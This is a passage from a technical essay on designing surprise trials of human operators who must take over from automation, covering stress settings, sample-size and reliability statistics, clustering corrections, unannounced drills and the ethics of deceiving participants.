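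Faults should also affect a realistic number of sensors. In two experiments by St-Cyr and Vicente, which the NRC also reviews, students controlled a simulated heating process using either a basic display or a more advanced graphical one that combined several readings. Random noise disturbed every sensor, and performance generally got worse with both displays. St-Cyr then increased the noise on selected sensors only, which is closer to what happens in a real plant. Students with the basic display were unaffected, but those with the graphical display still did worse. A company that tested only with noise on every sensor could easily reject the basic display for a weakness that would seldom show up in use.

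### Settings for each stress

The car example could use settings like these:

| Stress | What the tester sets | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded sensing | Type of fault | Loss, bias, delay or conflict |
| | Who is affected | The car (mud on the camera), the driver (a frozen speed display) or both (fog) |
| Repeated interventions | Earlier takeovers in the session | 2, 10 or 30 |
| | Time between them | 20 seconds, 2 minutes or 10 minutes |
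| | Rest before the measured takeover | None, 10 minutes or an hour |
| Ambiguous alerts | Share of alerts that are false | 10%, 50% or 90% |
| | Share of real failures with no alert | None, 10% or 50% |
| | Share of genuine alerts that conflict with another | None, 25% or 50% |

When there is mud on the camera, the driver can still check the car's warning against the road, but fog can prevent that check. The NRC summarises a 2019 Halden study in which two crews typically detected a false reading after someone raised it with the whole crew and they compared it with other indicators. Sometimes they detected it after opening a valve and finding that an indicator didn't respond. Testers should therefore list the checks available in each scenario and record whether anyone uses them.

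The spacing of interventions affects what a trial measures. The Flight Safety Foundation cites research suggesting that a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds. If a second failure follows after 20 seconds, the trial may measure how people recover from the first failure as well as how they handle the second. Testers may want this overlap to reproduce conditions like those on Lion Air 610, where MCAS reactivated about every 15 seconds, but it shouldn't happen by accident in a test of separate events.

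The NRC wants scenarios to include both a sudden rush of signals after a quiet period and a sudden lull after sustained work. It also recommends night shifts and repetitive tasks, where possible, to bring out fatigue. For a robotaxi support centre, the rush needs a shared cause, such as a power cut.

The false share is a proportion of all alerts, while the missing share is a proportion of real failures, so the tester has to calculate the alert mix from both. Suppose an operator faces 10 real failures in a session and 2 of them produce no alert, which leaves 8 genuine alerts. For 80% of all alerts to be false, the tester has to add 32 false ones, for a total of 40. Two of the 8 genuine alerts could then come with another alert that points to a different cause.

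### Choosing among thousands of combinations

The settings in the table allow 4 × 3<sup>7</sup>, or 8,748, combinations. With 60 new operators for each, the test would need more than half a million people.

A covering array can reduce the number of combinations to test. It is a list of combinations in which every pair of values appears together at least once, and 27 combinations are enough for these settings. Fog would appear at least once with 90% false alarms and at least once after 30 takeovers, but the array might not include a trial with all three. The crews on the accident flights faced a false reading, several alerts and repeated activations together. A covering array is a good way to find problems, but testers should also add the dangerous combinations they can already foresee.

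Because nobody can test every condition, O'Hara and Wachtel recommend a sample of conditions that varies in the ways most likely to affect performance. They want the sample to include multiple failures because, although nuclear plants are designed around single failures, experience shows that several often occur together. The NRC also warns against filling the sample with scenarios that are easy to run, familiar from textbooks or likely to go well.

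Operators can help identify events that would surprise them. Cruit, Kochan and colleagues (2022), in *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures*, interviewed 50 airline pilots. The pilots most often described aircraft system failures as surprising, followed by environmental events such as icing, then the behaviour of crew members or passengers. They also generally thought they handled unexpected events well. The interviews are useful for choosing scenarios, but they can't replace the trials.

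A test usually has more scenarios than any one crew can face in the time available. In an incomplete block design, each crew gets some of them, and the tester balances the sets so that no crew gets only easy ones. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random, because random assignment reliably evens out differences only when there are many crews. The tester should also vary the order of the scenarios.

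The work should be split into two stages. In the first, a few operators try many combinations of the three stresses, and the company fixes what goes wrong. In the second, many new operators face the few combinations that matter most, and the company measures how often they succeed. The first-stage results should not count towards the reliability figure, because the fixes changed the design.

### Operators and briefings

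GAMA's guidance on choosing pilots excludes anyone who helped write the scenario. The NRC also excludes people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews chosen for their skill. O'Hara and Wachtel would avoid an all-volunteer sample, but that is hard outside a company that can assign its staff. For the car, the tester could at least compare the volunteers' age and driving experience with those of the expected buyers.

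The NRC wants participants to practise until their performance is stable, but never on the test scenarios. This suits control room crews, who train for years. If a car's buyers get only ten minutes with a salesperson, that much practice would make the trial results better than buyers would achieve, so drivers in the trial should get only the same ten minutes.

An experimenter who knows that the camera is about to fail may unintentionally warn the operator by stopping talking or glancing at the screen. O'Hara and Wachtel recommend a double-blind procedure where possible, so that neither the operator nor the person dealing with them knows what is coming. In the car test, a computer could choose the run and start the fault while the experimenter reads from a script.

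A small rehearsal, with people who won't take part in the real test, will reveal many of these problems.

### Fixing the success criterion beforehand

The deadline should come from the hazard, such as the time until the car leaves its lane. Response times from earlier studies are a poor substitute because they depend so much on the set-up. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a review for the FAA, describes simulator studies from the early 1980s which concluded that pilots should have 8 to 11 seconds to respond to an urgent alert, including five or six seconds to decide what to do. In a later simulation of a collision-avoidance system, pilots took between one and seven seconds. With a newer prototype they took less than two, but they had a preliminary warning 40 seconds earlier and got several of these alerts in the session.

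Cardosi and colleagues advise treating simulator results as the best case. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* reports that David Woods, a professor at Ohio State University, thinks pilots tend to respond faster in simulators and that a response of 5 to 10 seconds might take twice as long in reality. The evidence on cars is less clear, since drivers in one comparison responded faster on the road than in the simulator. The NRC recommends a margin of error. Testers should set its size by measuring a similar task in both settings, not by applying a general rule.

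Testers also need written rules for awkward results. FAA staff told Cardosi and colleagues that they wanted more specific guidance for their evaluations of pilots, for instance on when a crew may repeat a failed attempt and when to discount a pilot as an outlier. Experts used to decide these questions case by case without documenting their decisions. If 19 of 20 pilots succeed and the experts discard the one who failed, the success rate rises from 95% to 100%.

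If the safety driver stops a trial after the deadline, the trial is a failure. If the safety driver stops it before the deadline, nobody knows what the driver being tested would have done, so the cautious choice is to count it as a failure too.

An operator who takes over at every alert will catch every failure that triggers an alert, so the criterion should also limit needless interventions. In most simulators these have no consequences for the operator, whereas someone who shuts down a real plant for no reason has to explain it to management. The NRC mentions that the absence of such conflicts between safety and productivity may limit a validation. A tester could restore some of the pressure by paying drivers for finishing a book chapter during the drive or arriving on time.

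### Checking that the stress was felt

The Dutch researchers who staged an unannounced stall asked the pilots afterwards whether it had surprised them, and the three stresses need similar checks. For degraded sensing, testers should confirm from a recording that the false reading reached the display. After repeated interventions, operators can rate how sleepy or busy they felt. For ambiguous alerts, testers can ask operators what share of the alerts seemed false and compare the answer with the true share.

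Testers should save these questions for the end because, as O'Hara and Wachtel point out, a question during a scenario can lead people to look for information they would otherwise have missed. For example, asking "How confident are you in the speed reading?" comes close to telling participants that the reading is wrong.

A trial can still be valid if the driver never noticed the alert, since failing to notice is one way a takeover can fail. The check only has to establish that the driver could have noticed it. If a driver says they expected the system failure, the trial stays in the results but no longer counts as a surprise trial. The tester has to adopt this rule before seeing who succeeded, or they may be tempted to find reasons to exclude failed takeovers.

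### What a test without failures proves

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule that also applies to takeover tests. If a complication hasn't occurred in *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The rule works for more than about 30 independent cases. After 60 independent takeovers without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 5%.

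To plan a test, engineers can turn this around. Quality Digest gives the formula

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*),

where *C* is the confidence required, *R* is the reliability to demonstrate and *n* is the number of trials, all of which must succeed. Rounding up, showing 95% reliability with 95% confidence takes 59 trials, and showing 99% takes 299.

Even a good design may fail such a test. If drivers really succeed 99.5% of the time, they fail half as often as the 99% claim allows, but the chance of at least one failure in 299 trials is still 78%. A company can plan for this by allowing one failure from the start, which raises the number of trials to 473. It can't run 299 trials, see a failure and then continue until the figures look better, because a bad design would sometimes pass that way too.

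Companies often have other evidence, such as bench tests or experience with an earlier model, so they may argue that they need fewer trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) includes such evidence cautiously. The assessor states only the prior beliefs they can justify, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

Suppose an assessor is already 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. In the worst case, the remaining 20% of probability lies just above the 1% limit, where failures are hardest to detect. If the trials are independent, the assessor then needs 173 without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 326. Prior evidence can therefore save many trials, but only if it is strong, and the calculation doesn't test whether the 80% was justified. Someone who shared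 Boeing's assumptions about pilots would have thought they were strong prior evidence.

### Ten trials from one person

All these numbers depend on the trials being independent. Ten takeovers by one driver are not, because a quick, careful driver will tend to succeed every time and a sleepy one may fail repeatedly.

Medical researchers have this problem when they survey several patients from each practice. They measure the similarity within a group with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. If ρ is 0, results from one driver are no more alike than results from different drivers. If it is 1, each driver always succeeds or always fails, and there is no point in testing anyone twice. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* gives a formula that links ρ to the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Rearranged,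 with *k* trials per person, it is

design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ.

For 40 operators with 10 trials each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 400 trials are equivalent to about 400 / 3.7, or 108, independent trials. If no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate under the 3/*n* rule is about 2.8%. A tester who ignored the clustering would report 0.75%.

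Running more trials per person adds little information. If the same 40 operators each did 100 trials, the 4,000 trials would be equivalent to only 130 independent ones, and no number of trials per person could raise that figure above 40 / 0.3, or about 133. Recruiting 80 people for 5 trials each keeps the number of trials at 400 but makes them equivalent to about 182 independent ones.

The correlation is often a guess. If nobody fails, the tester can't tell from the results whether failures would cluster in a few people, and has to take a value from a similar study or report the result for several values. At a correlation of 0.6, the 400 trials would give only as much information as 63 independent trials.

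This correction deals with differences between people, but not with the effect of practice on the average.

### Combining ordinary and rare conditions

A single reliability figure has to give each condition its proper weight. Software engineers call the frequencies of the different demands on a system its operational profile. They estimate the failure probability for each type of demand and then combine these with the profile, as *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes. For an override, the calculation is

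*R* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*R*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*R*<sub>2</sub> + … ,

where each *p* is the share of override situations that occur in a condition and each *R* is the reliability in that condition.

Suppose that 95% of these situations are ordinary, with a reliability of 0.99. Another 4% involve degraded sensing, where reliability is 0.80, and 1% are silent failures, where it is 0.50. The overall reliability is

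0.95 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.9775.

People fail in 2.25% of cases, more than twice the 1% rate that testing only in ordinary conditions would give. The two rare conditions make up 5% of the situations but account for 58% of the failures.

The result depends heavily on how often the rare conditions occur, which is usually the least certain part. Here is the same calculation with three different profiles:

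| Ordinary | Degraded sensing | Silent failure | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.24% |
| 95% | 4% | 1% | 2.25% |
| 85% | 10% | 5% | 5.35% |

The operators perform equally well in every row, but the highest failure rate is more than four times the lowest. Uncertainty about their performance matters much less in this example. If the 0.50 for silent failures came from 20 successes among 40 operators, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.34 and 0.66. Across that range, the overall failure rate in the middle row would vary only from about 2.1% to 2.4%. A company in this position would learn more from measuring how often its sensors fail silently than from testing another hundred operators.

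The calculation should use the share of *override situations* that involve a degraded sensor, not the share of driving time. If the sensors are degraded for 1% of driving time but the car is ten times as likely to need an override when they are, degraded sensing accounts for about 9% of override situations.

Logs can supply some of these frequencies, but not the frequency of silent failures, because the car doesn't detect them. Even if a log recorded every silent failure, finding none in 200 override situations would be compatible with a true share of up to 1.5%. Reports written by people are incomplete too. In *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a talk on flight test safety, Joslin says that aviation's reporting systems concentrate on pilots' errors and have no standard way to record successful interventions. Without those records, nobody can count how often pilots had to intervene. The proposed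 scale would categorise successful interventions too, but Joslin tried it on voluntary reports, which can't show the total number of interventions either.

A sensible response is to report a range. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) assesses groups of AI agents by dividing their tasks into types, estimating the failure probability for each type and combining the results over an uncertain usage profile. When the usage log is small, it allows for a range of prior beliefs about usage, because any single prior would be hard to defend. The same approach would suit human override, where a regulator could ask whether the system is still acceptable at the bad end of the range.

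### First exposures run out

A person can experience an event for the first time only once, so claiming 99% reliability for drivers who have never experienced a blocked camera would require testing 299 drivers, all of whom succeed.

Testers can learn a little more from each person by using different events. Suppose 60 drivers each face a blocked camera, a silent drift and a false alarm. Each event is new to every driver, but after the first one they will probably suspect that more are coming. If each event comes first for a third of the drivers, testers get 20 observations of it from drivers who don't yet have that suspicion. Even if all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

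Testers can use the later events to measure how much earlier events changed the response, by comparing drivers who had the blocked camera first with those who had it third. If the difference is small, there is some reason to combine the results, though with 20 people in each group only a large difference would be obvious.

Waiting before retesting a driver also helps somewhat. After a year, the driver may have stopped expecting a failure but will probably still remember how to respond. The retest is therefore a fair test of a driver with some experience, but not of a first exposure.

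For most systems, then, nobody can demonstrate before the system goes on sale that operators are very reliable on first exposure. In practice, developers can claim lower operator reliability, design the system to need the operator less often, or keep collecting data on first exposures once people are using it.

### Unannounced drills in live operation

A drill during normal work reaches operators who are not expecting a test, which is very hard to arrange in a laboratory. But a drill can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. It should be safe whether the operator responds well, badly or not at all, which rules out drills on many systems. An airline can't block a sensor on a passenger flight, but it can add an unannounced failure to a simulator session that the pilot attends anyway. A carmaker can't let a customer's car drift towards oncoming traffic, but it can send a takeover request on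 an empty, straight road while the automation is still working. A startled driver might still swerve, so the carmaker would have to show that the drill is safe enough.

Drills suit AI agents much better. A company could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands, like those Anthropic showed its paid testers, in its employees' ordinary work. A robotaxi company could slip a recorded request with a known answer into a remote agent's queue, but only at quiet times, to avoid delaying real cars. The drill would therefore measure how often remote agents give wrong answers but not how they cope with a surge.

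Drills can also change the behavior they measure. If 1 permission request in 1,000 is dangerous and a company plants another 5, requests that look dangerous become six times as common. Employees may then read more carefully, and the measured refusal rate will hold only while the drills continue. One solution is to run the drills permanently, as many airports do with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and afterwards tells the screener that the weapon wasn't real.

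The opposite risk is that people take a real emergency for a drill. If five out of six alarms are drills, an operator who has learned this may respond slowly to the real one. Operators should therefore have to respond to a drill as they would to a real event, and learn that it was a drill only after they have finished. Someone must also be able to cancel the drill immediately if a real problem occurs.

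### Deception and the risk of harm

Surprise trials nearly always involve some deception, as the unannounced stall and the hidden-driver experiments did. Participants can't consent to the details without spoiling the trial, but they can agree beforehand that the researchers will withhold some information and that an emergency may occur. This makes the emergency slightly less surprising, but that seems a reasonable trade-off because the alternative is to frighten people who never agreed to it.

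The researchers should explain the deception as soon as the session ends. Participants may then tell their colleagues, which is a problem when every crew comes from the same plant. Asking them to keep quiet helps, as does testing everybody within a few days. Delaying the explanation for weeks would protect the experiment better, but it would leave participants worrying about a staged failure.

An explanation may not undo everything a participant has learned. A pilot who has just ignored three false stall warnings could be slower to respond to a real one the next day. GAMA lists persistent spatial disorientation as another risk. A session could therefore end with a real warning and the correct response to it, followed by a break before the pilot flies again. A driver who has spent two hours in a simulator may also need a break before driving home.

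People also need protection from their employers. If operators can lose their jobs over a failed trial, they have a strong reason to find out when the next one is coming, and the test stops being a surprise. The company can usually learn what it needs from anonymous results. A support agent who gets every planted request wrong is a harder case, because leaving them at work puts the public at risk. Before the drills begin, the company should decide when it will identify someone and whether that leads to retraining or something worse, and it should tell its staff.

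Bystanders haven't agreed to take part in a trial on a public road, so it should expose them to no more danger than ordinary driving does. This limits how realistic a test can be. The most serious combinations, such as a silent steering failure in fog after an hour of false alarms, should be tested in a simulator or on a closed track, even though people may behave differently there.
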